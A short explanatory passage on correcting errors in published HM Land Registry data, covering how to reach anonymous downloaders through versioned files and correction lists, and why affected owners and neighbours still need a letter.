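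Anonymous users are harder to reach. People downloaded land and property data from HM Land Registry's public platform more than 580,000 times in 2025–26, and a company may have copied a file into its own product. An authority can give every published file a version number and publish a machine-readable list of corrections. Users who check the list can correct their copies, but the authority can't make them do so.

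Owners and neighbours also need a letter, even if the authority has already corrected the entry. They may have signed a contract or paid a bill because of the error, and may not know that they can claim the money back.
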